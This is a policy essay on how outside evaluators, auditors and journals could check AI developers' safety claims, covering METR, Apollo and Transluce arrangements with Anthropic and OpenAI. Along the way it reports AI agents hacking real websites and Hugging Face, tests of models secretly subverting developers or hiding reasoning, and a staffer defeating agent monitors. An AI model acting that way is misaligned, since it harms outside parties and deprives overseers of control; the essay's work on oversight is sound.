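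Anthropic did not use the veto, even on the May review, which was critical. In March, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor, and it reported no other redactions in either review. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed a missing review and drawn their own conclusions, though they would not have learned what METR had found. A reviewer might still soften its language to avoid a veto, and readers would be unable to tell.

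Anthropic accepted less control over another METR project at about the same time. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is METR's own assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but according to METR they "had no editorial control". So Anthropic can protect its secrets without a general veto.

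Even after the new policy, the veto still applied to METR's October review of the misalignment section in the August 2026 risk report. This may not contradict the promise that reviewers can publish what they like, because the full procedure applies only when review is mandatory or the trust requests it. Anthropic seems free to set other terms for a voluntary review.

A request from the trust therefore matters even if METR would review the report anyway. After reading the August report, thezvi recommended that the trust request a review of at least the next one. If it had made a request in August, the rules on choosing reviewers would have applied, along with those on reviewers' freedom to publish if the review was public.

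METR's October review did not cover the August report's sections on biological weapons and automated research. SecureBio wrote the virology test, and its staff are better qualified than METR's to judge the biological evidence. It has published a report on a recent Anthropic risk report. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of its private evidence on the chemical and biological risks of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

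Anthropic has also agreed to work with METR on an independent review of the three incidents in which Claude hacked real websites. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest went undetected for about three months. Members of Congress have asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full and to say when it will do so. Under the terms of METR's 2026 reviews, Anthropic could have blocked publication of the findings.

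## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

METR could read Anthropic's risk reports in full and question the staff, but Anthropic had written the reports and chosen the evidence in them. Outside assessors could instead gather evidence themselves. For example, an assessor with an account on one of Anthropic's contractor platforms could have entered a dangerous request and seen that the classifiers did not stop it.

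Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside an AI developer, usually in its offices, with access to some of its internal models, data and staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that on-site inspection is already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. AI evaluators have mostly tested models remotely. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers hold the data, logs and models that an evaluation needs, so they largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and which results become public.

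Remote testing also tends to come late. Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to hack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to work as an embedded assessor. But a test shortly before release does come too late if a model escapes during internal testing.

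METR made the first two attempts at embedded assessment. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

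### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work permanently inside the company, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They would be able to publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that this was the first of three steps in Amodei's plan to slow AI development, and that Anthropic committed to it regardless of what other companies did.

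Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is easier to satisfy than the chief executives' pledges, because a company can work with an evaluator without showing it much.

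### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Two months later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced that it would work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessments concentrate on how well OpenAI's models behave, and how well its safeguards work, during training and internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, who also went through Anthropic's August risk report.)

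METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR project, on its monitoring systems.

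Researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but it is not an independent check on what OpenAI tells the public. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

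Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually full terms. The team will have access to a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and can read the models' raw reasoning. It can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

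Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can reject individual members of the team over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest, and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI has kept internal, so the public would not read about the worst behaviour if it appeared only in one of those models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still receive the full report.

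### Apollo's terms in detail

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them or their successors. OpenAI has put this to Apollo as four claims to check:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers.
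- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar design, in which assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the result publicly. This resembles refereeing a paper, except that the assessors can run new experiments and search the developer's records. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, test results, records of changes to the training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Some of its researchers will explain the context.

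Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. Each will cover Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not answer. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, even if it is evidence for one of Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

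The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo may publish information from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for two weeks, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and report it if it found one. If the records were missing, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

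A reasonable argument for this rule is that an employee may be mistaken, and a casual remark is weak evidence for a public accusation. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over claims that Apollo cannot check elsewhere. Readers would learn that something was missing but might not learn what.

### Whether this counts as employee-like access

Critics do not think OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow remits, only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's pre-approved list approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and an employee with bad news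 might not want the company to know about it.

Transluce also states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and is glad that it agreed to the work voluntarily, but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can get formal statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

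The lack of standards is a poor excuse, because Altman's pledge included one, namely the access an employee has. OpenAI still has practical reasons to start small. Assessors who work on site may come across trade secrets unrelated to their task, and an internal messaging system contains many. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the restrictions are temporary.

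Limits on access may already be affecting the results. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them if they did. A report that reaches no conclusion for this reason would still be useful, provided readers don't take it as evidence that the models are safe.

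### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic moved first to hire the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and try to break their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years.

Accenture is an awkward choice of assessor for Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That reliance gives Accenture some reason to want Claude to be safe, but it would also make Accenture reluctant to report publicly that Claude is dangerous. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, and says it is paying directly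 because neither exists yet.

The arrangement with METR is closer to what Amodei promised. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early talks with Hugging Face. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, a description that METR fits better than Accenture does.

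EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. Anthropic says it can veto METR's reviews of the written risk reports but not these employees' findings. Anthropic can require redactions in categories that the two sides defined in advance, but it decides which passages fall into them.

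Charnock and colleagues' recommendations offer a useful comparison.

| | Charnock and colleagues recommend | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Permanent, under the September pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Equal to that of employees who do similar work | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, data and staff | A handful of models and selected tests |
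| What the company may redact | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Charnock and colleagues also want assessors to publish detailed reports at least every three months, and the developer to reply with a plan that states which recommendations it will adopt. Serious disputes would go to the board or a similar body. These measures would not let assessors delay a model, and it would be up to governments to act when the other channels fail.

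METR's arrangement is too new to judge by its results. Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support embedded assessors, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

An assessor can do excellent work and have no effect. In November 2026, the Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three co-authors examined how companies had responded to past findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in steps.

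| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks | 211 |
| Those that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those with no specific and proportionate company response on the public record | 154 (86.0%) |

To count, a response had to be a specific, publicly documented measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings received such a response.

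The study measures what companies documented, which may be much less than what they did. If a government institute finds a jailbreak that gets instructions for a weapon out of a model, and the company fixes its filter within a week but tells nobody, the study counts no response. The same is true if the company announces "improved safeguards" without mentioning the institute. A company might have good security reasons to keep quiet, since a detailed account of a fix can help attackers get around it. It might also have investigated a finding and decided, perhaps correctly, that the finding was wrong.

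So the study does not show that developers ignored 86% of significant findings, because they may have fixed some without reporting it. But unreported fixes would have to be very common for the developers' record to be good. If companies had fixed half of the 154 this way, they would still have left 77 unaddressed, or 43% of all the significant findings. Readers also can't tell from an unreported fix whether the current model still has the problem.

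Governments seldom acted on the findings either. The Belfer Center study found some sign that policymakers had used 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Casper and colleagues compare this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and want formal procedures that make AI companies respond to findings, fix problems and let someone verify the fixes. Journals impose a mild version of this when they require authors to answer criticism. An AI developer could adopt that version now by publishing a reply to every serious outside finding, including those it rejects.

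### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits, which would be broader than the current pilots. Independent experts would use a developer's confidential information to verify its safety and security claims and compare its practices with accepted standards. They count an AI system as "frontier" if it is no more than about a year behind the most capable. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and protects its models from theft, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold.

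Some audits would justify more confidence than others, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. The proposal makes this the near-term goal for the leading developers.
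- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The levels would stop a company from advertising a brief check as a full inspection. They also show that nobody can yet offer the strongest assurance. OpenAI's pilots probably fall between levels 1 and 2, because the assessors see a good deal of private material but each covers only a small part of the company.

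Auditors would also state the conditions under which their finding held, and the finding would lapse if, say, the company changed the model or its safeguards. Journal articles don't expire, so people can keep citing a safety result long after the developer has replaced the system it describes.

Brundage and colleagues worry that developers will seek out lenient auditors. They propose standard terms, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and other ways of paying for audits. They also want an official body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US board that supervises the accountants of listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal, and all three organisations could gain work from it. That is a good reason to want someone else to supervise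 the auditors, though not a reason to reject the proposal.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, does not require an outside audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new model, they must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though a developer could apparently comply by stating that it had used none.

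Under SB 53, California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and others argue that the state will need a stronger system of outside evaluation for this to work. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315 repeats the requirement to describe the use of third parties and also makes large developers hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The audits should catch companies that break their own published rules, but may do less about rules that are too weak, since the auditor's job is to check compliance.

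The European Union's code of practice requires outside testing of the models themselves, with some exceptions. But signing the code is voluntary, and the evaluators do not have to work inside the company. Neither the European code nor the American laws described here would require OpenAI to give Apollo the same access as an employee.

### What an audit can establish, and what peer review adds

An auditor can check facts about the company that no manuscript could prove, such as whether a monitor was running in March, whether the developer ran a biology test and left out the result, and whether the model in the system card is the one customers use. The auditor can look at the logs, question the people who ran the test and try the safeguard, much as the FDA can compare a drug company's published results with the raw data.

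But an audit can confirm that a developer ran a test as described even if the test was bad. An auditor could have verified that Anthropic correctly recorded every answer to its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, even though the form was badly designed. METR noticed that flaw, and a good auditor would too, but a team that mainly checks compliance might not. People who are good at inspecting a company's computers don't necessarily know how to design a survey or judge a virology experiment.

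Peer review is better suited to questions of method because people can debate them in the open. If a journal publishes a test and its reviewers' objections, a virologist who has never dealt with OpenAI can join the debate. Outsiders can't debate a finding this way if OpenAI has redacted the evidence. In October, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access is not enough if evaluators lack the right expertise or use methods too different for their results to be compared, according to EconoTimes.

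A journal, rather than the company, can also choose the reviewers, as *Nature* did for DeepSeek's paper. Those reviewers had no contract or future access to DeepSeek's offices that depended on pleasing the company. OpenAI, by contrast, picked its four assessors and can reject individual members of Transluce's team.

Assessors' own reports could also use independent peer review. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had to rely on AI agents to read much of the evidence, so other researchers might reasonably ask how the two organizations checked the agents' work and what the agents could have missed. METR publishes its findings on its own website, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and no outside editor has to approve them.

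## Free venues with outside reviewers

METR, OpenAI and Anthropic could send their findings to outside reviewers without founding a new journal. Open Research Europe, Peer Community In and the Alignment Journal charge authors nothing, and no AI developer owns any of them. They organise review quite differently, but all three would have trouble with secret evidence about a new AI model.

### Posting first and reviewing afterwards

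The European Commission launched Open Research Europe (ORE) in 2021 for researchers with EU funding, and originally hired the publisher F1000 to run it. ORE uses post-publication open review, whereas journals usually review articles before publishing them. Under the original system, staff made basic checks on an article and posted it, marked as awaiting review. They then invited reviewers and published each review under the reviewer's name.

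Each reviewer approved the article, approved it with reservations, or did not approve it. The article passed once it had two approvals, or one approval and two approvals with reservations. Authors could reply and post a new version, and reviewers could change their verdicts, so an article's status might improve over several months. No editor accepted or rejected articles. An article that failed stayed online with the unfavourable reviews beside it.

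If a developer posted a system card this way on launch day, its first readers would see it without reviews. A report could also pass while two of its three reviewers still had reservations, and such a pass would be a weak basis for telling the public that a model was safe.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took over ORE in November 2026. According to CERN's *A new chapter for Open Research Europe*, the platform still offers transparent peer review and public comments. ORE published more than 1,500 articles by more than 7,800 authors in its first five years. Those figures show that researchers were willing to use it, but they don't measure how long reviews took or what mistakes reviewers caught.

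Open Research Europe's *How ORE works* gives a budget of €16.6 million for 2026 to 2030, or about €3.3 million a year. The European Commission pays 60%, and a group of national research funders and institutions pays the rest. If ORE kept publishing about 300 articles a year, each would cost about €11,000, which is more than many commercial journals charge. The actual cost per article should be lower, because many more researchers can now use the platform.

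The Commission also enforces the EU's rules on AI, so a developer could fairly object that its regulator would be paying for most of the review. However, several countries' research funders share the cost, and CERN runs the service. A journal funded by a developer alone would have a more direct conflict of interest.

Most American developers would probably not be eligible anyway. The Brussels Times' *Open access publishing expands as EU platform scraps fees for 11 countries* (2026) reports that ORE has opened to researchers at institutions in 11 European countries, including France, Germany and Switzerland, whether or not they have EU funding. An engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco would not normally qualify. But a researcher at a German university who had tested one of OpenAI's models could submit a paper about it, and could probably name as co-authors any OpenAI staff who had helped.

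A developer could also copy the platform. ORE runs on Open Journal Systems, free software that 58,000 journals use, and CERN will give away the features it has built for ORE. The developer would still have to find independent reviewers.

### Separating the review from the journal

Peer Community In (PCI) is a non-profit organisation that reviews preprints and leaves their publication to others. *Peer Community In and Peer Community Journal* (Class, Bourguet and Guillemaud, 2026) describes the process. Bourguet and Guillemaud helped to found PCI, so they are not neutral about its merits.

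An author posts a preprint, then submits it to the PCI community that covers its field. A researcher from that community, called a recommender, acts as editor, finding reviewers and deciding whether the paper is good enough. If it is, PCI publishes the reviews along with a recommendation that explains the paper's merits.

The author can then leave the preprint where it is, submit it to an ordinary journal, or send it to *Peer Community Journal*. This diamond journal accepts every preprint that PCI has recommended and nothing else, so its staff cannot reject a recommended paper because they dislike the findings.

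An AI developer could adopt the same rule for its own journal. It would promise to publish only the reports that an independent community recommended, and all of them, including critical reports by outsiders. The company would pay for the website and production but would have no say in what appeared. It could still post other reports on its ordinary website, but readers would know that the community had not recommended them.

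PCI is less useful when a report is bad, because it does not publish its reviews of preprints that it rejects. If reviewers found that the main argument of a developer's risk report did not work, the developer would receive their criticism in private. The public would see only a preprint without a recommendation, and could not tell whether reviewers had found a fatal flaw or the developer had never asked for a review. ORE would publish the negative reviews on the same page as the report.

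A recommendation can at least appear without waiting for a journal to produce the final article, which can take months. Another open access journal accepted Class and colleagues' own paper about five weeks after submission, then published it seven months later. One paper is little evidence about journals in general, but a safety report delayed that long could come out after its model has been replaced.

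Class and colleagues write that many institutions and journals consider a PCI recommendation about as good as acceptance by a journal, and that the numbers of submissions and communities are growing. This is evidence of demand, but a review service can be popular without being especially good at finding errors. PCI is working on stricter checks at submission, and it promotes registered reports, which a developer could use for a planned biology test.

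The hardest part would be finding a suitable community. A recommender in ecology would not know whether OpenAI had used the right version of a virology test. Specialists in AI evaluation might have to form a new community, with enough members outside the large developers that someone without a conflict of interest could handle each report.

### A journal for alignment research

The Alignment Journal seems a more suitable venue for a safety report. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. A group of researchers founded the journal because they thought existing venues served the subject poorly. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions.

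In September the Alignment Journal named its funders. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has added some money, and NTT Research, part of a Japanese telecommunications group, provides in-kind support. The journal operates under a non-profit called Principles of Intelligence and expects to become an independent non-profit later. Before the launch, one of the organisers wrote that accepting money from AI developers would not be worth the added risk of bias.

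Some of the journal's editors and advisers work for AI developers. Benjamin Van Roy, one of eight senior editors, is a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind. Another senior editor, Tim Rudner, is chief scientist at Vijil, a much smaller AI company. Of the seven advisers, Jacob Tsimerman is on OpenAI's safety team, and Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna were Google DeepMind researchers when they joined the journal. Another adviser, Paul Christiano, started the model-testing work that later became part of METR.

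A knowledgeable board without any such ties would be hard to assemble, and the journal's rules reduce the risk. The senior editors decide what to publish. They also approve and remove one another, so a funder cannot simply dismiss an editor it dislikes. Advisers do not normally handle papers, but one may agree to hear complaints about the editors as an ombudsman. These arrangements are provisional because the journal has not yet adopted formal governance.

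The greatest obstacle for a developer is the journal's scope. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They reject several kinds of paper without review, including "capability or propensity evaluations without an accompanying theoretical or conceptual advance". Capability evaluations test what a model can do and propensity evaluations test what it tends to do, so the rule would exclude most of a system card.

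OpenAI's report of o3's virology score would almost certainly fail this test. The score matters a great deal to someone deciding whether o3 is dangerous, but a theorist would learn little from it about AI systems in general. The journal is also unlikely to review papers on AI governance or the practical security of model weights, which would exclude other parts of a risk report.

The journal does welcome "rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems", as well as negative results such as a counterexample to a claimed guarantee. Anthropic could not submit its August risk report as it stands, but it could write a paper on the report's central claim, that its models cannot reliably hide harmful reasoning. If the paper explained under what conditions any model would fail to hide its reasoning, the tests on Claude could serve as supporting evidence.

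On the day the Alignment Journal opened, its homepage listed four papers under review and none as published. Together the four papers needed nine reviewers and had three. All were about alignment in general. One, for example, sets out when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions even if no single reviewer is trustworthy. Nobody could yet judge how good the journal's reviewing was, because it had not published any papers.

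### Reviewers' summaries

The Alignment Journal will publish each accepted paper with a summary by one of the paper's reviewers, next to the authors' abstract. In it, the reviewer explains what the paper does, where it is weak and who should read it. The journal called this a "reviewer abstract" in its April 2026 plans and now calls it a "review summary". The discussion between authors and reviewers stays confidential, which the organisers hope will make it more honest.

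The organisers tried this on papers from a 2025 conference. One was about how AI models gain abilities as they grow. According to its abstract, general capabilities emerge abruptly once a model reaches a certain size. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, explained that the paper described an idealised system in which nothing is learned, and that its practical implications were still unclear. Someone who saw only that the paper had been reviewed would not have known this.

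A similar summary could be useful for a system card, which may run to hundreds of pages. For o3, a reviewer could have warned in two sentences about the easier version of the virology test. Journalists would be more likely to read that than a long exchange between referees.

But under the April plans, authors who cannot get a summary changed may withdraw the paper, and then the journal publishes nothing. The organisers found very little conflict over summaries at the conference, where the authors were academics and independent researchers with little money at stake. A company about to sell a model would have more reason to withdraw. The journal lists papers publicly while they are under review, so people might notice one disappear, but they would not know whether the editors rejected it or the company withdrew it.

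For a safety report, the editor should be able to publish the summary even if the developer withdraws. If the developer agrees to this before the review begins, readers will have more reason to believe a favourable summary.

### The cost of reviewing a risk report

The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, which few journals do. In April it gave an example of a possible pay scale, and the rates now in force may differ:

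- a base payment of $100 plus $20 a page, not counting appendices
- double the base payment for an excellent review
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the summary

An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600.

Anthropic's August risk report has 186 pages. If every page counted, one standard review would cost $3,820 before bonuses ($100 plus $20 a page), and three would cost $11,460. If all three reviews were excellent and arrived two weeks early, and one reviewer also wrote the summary, the total would be $23,820. The journal might pay less, because it does not count appendices and has considered a cap on page counts.

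These sums would be large for the journal but negligible for Anthropic. The journal considered an average of about $3,000 a paper reasonable, so three standard reviews of one risk report would use up the money for nearly four ordinary papers.

The rate might still be too low for the work. The fastest review by a team at METR took three weeks. If one reviewer spent three 40-hour weeks on the August report, $3,820 would come to about $32 an hour, which is not much for an expert in virology or computer security. At that price, an editor could expect a careful reading but probably not a new analysis of the data.

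There is little evidence so far that payment makes reviews better or faster. The organisers of the 2025 conference offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the summary, or about $850 per paper. The first reviews came in promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors after the conference. The organisers could not tell how much of the early speed was due to the money rather than the conference deadline.

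Payment also creates problems. The organisers worry that editors might reward their friends, or that reviewers might think favourable reviews pay better. They also expect that some government employees, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, could not accept the money. If this deterred the institute's staff from reviewing, safety reports would lose some of the most experienced evaluators. The organisers would let such reviewers direct their fee to a charity, but admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

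If a developer covers the cost, it should pay the journal a fixed sum for each report before the review starts, so that it cannot withhold the money after a bad verdict. It should have no part in deciding who receives a bonus.

### A developer's report at each venue

Suppose a developer's report concludes that its new model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon. The table shows roughly what would happen to the report at each venue, based on ORE's original review system and the Alignment Journal's April plans.

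| | ORE | Peer Community In | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle to submission | The authors' country or funding | A suitable community might not exist | Most evaluations are outside its scope |
| Who chooses the reviewers | The platform's staff | A recommender from the community | Usually an action editor, under a senior editor |
| What the public sees before the review | The report | The report, as a preprint | The report, as a preprint |
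| What the public sees of the review | Every review | The reviews, if PCI recommends the report | A summary, if the journal accepts the report |
| What happens to a report that fails | It stays online with its reviews | It remains a preprint | It remains a preprint |

At all three venues, the public could read the report before it is reviewed, so the developer would not have to delay its release. The Alignment Journal requires authors to post a preprint on a recognised server such as arXiv, which would also serve as an independent archive.

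The venues also differ in how much the developer could influence who reviews its work. Authors may suggest reviewers to the Alignment Journal, but its editors plan to invite at most one of those suggested. Researchers can also nominate themselves, which might bring in a virologist the editors didn't know of. It might also bring in an employee of a rival developer or a campaigner with a fixed opinion of the company, so the editor would have to check each volunteer's interests.

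ORE would give the public the most information about a weak report. PCI would be the easiest to adapt, since specialists could form a new community without changing the basic process. The Alignment Journal has the most relevant editors, but they do not want this kind of paper, though the board is free to widen the scope. For now, a developer would do better to send the journal its theoretical arguments and look elsewhere for a review of its test results.

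### Handling confidential evidence

The developer in this example would leave the most dangerous material out of the public report. Reviewers would need to see some of it, including the questions about biological weapons and the model's answers, to know whether the conclusion was right.

Each venue would therefore need two versions of the report and two versions of each review. Reviewers would read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, send the editor an unrestricted review, and then write a public one without the secret details. ORE has no editor of the usual kind, so a staff member with security training would have to manage this. At PCI the recommender could do it, but recommenders are unpaid academics and might reasonably refuse responsibility for instructions that could help someone make a weapon.

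ORE would also need to change how it counts verdicts. Suppose two reviewers read only the public version of a report and approve it, while a third reads the model's answers, finds that several would help an attacker, and does not approve. Under the original rule, the report would pass with two approvals, although the only reviewer who had seen the evidence rejected it. ORE could solve this by stating what each reviewer had seen and requiring at least one approval from someone with full access.

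The Alignment Journal's advisory board would be the first problem. Advisers have "a full window" into the editorial process, and one of them, Van Roy, works for OpenAI. Anthropic would be unlikely to send its unredacted report to a system that an OpenAI employee could open. The journal would have to keep such files separate, and Van Roy would have to stay out of any decision on a competitor's report, including appeals, which the full board normally handles.

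AI tools could leak the evidence too. The Alignment Journal does not want to stop reviewers from using AI models, and it may itself supply reports from specialist AI review services. This is sensible for a public preprint, but a reviewer who pasted Anthropic's private test questions into ChatGPT would give them to OpenAI. The organisers of AAAI-26, the conference that gave every paper an AI review, had a contract that barred the model's provider from storing the manuscripts or training on them. A journal could make a similar arrangement, or require reviewers to use a model on an offline computer.

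Even with good security, somebody must decide what the public version of a review may contain. The developer would want the last word, especially on biological weapons, and might refuse to take part without it. If the developer has the last word, the editor could publish how many passages it removed against the reviewer's wishes, and ask the reviewer to state whether those passages affected the verdict. Readers would at least know that they were not getting the full argument. The Alignment Journal already plans something similar for ordinary papers, by having the reviewer's summary mention any data or code that the authors have not shared.

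The venue would also need a record of the secret version, in case a court or regulator later asked what the reviewers had read. Instead of storing the file, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the developer later produced a different version, its hash would not match. This would cost almost nothing, but it would only help if the developer kept the original, so the venue should require the developer to keep it for a fixed number of years.
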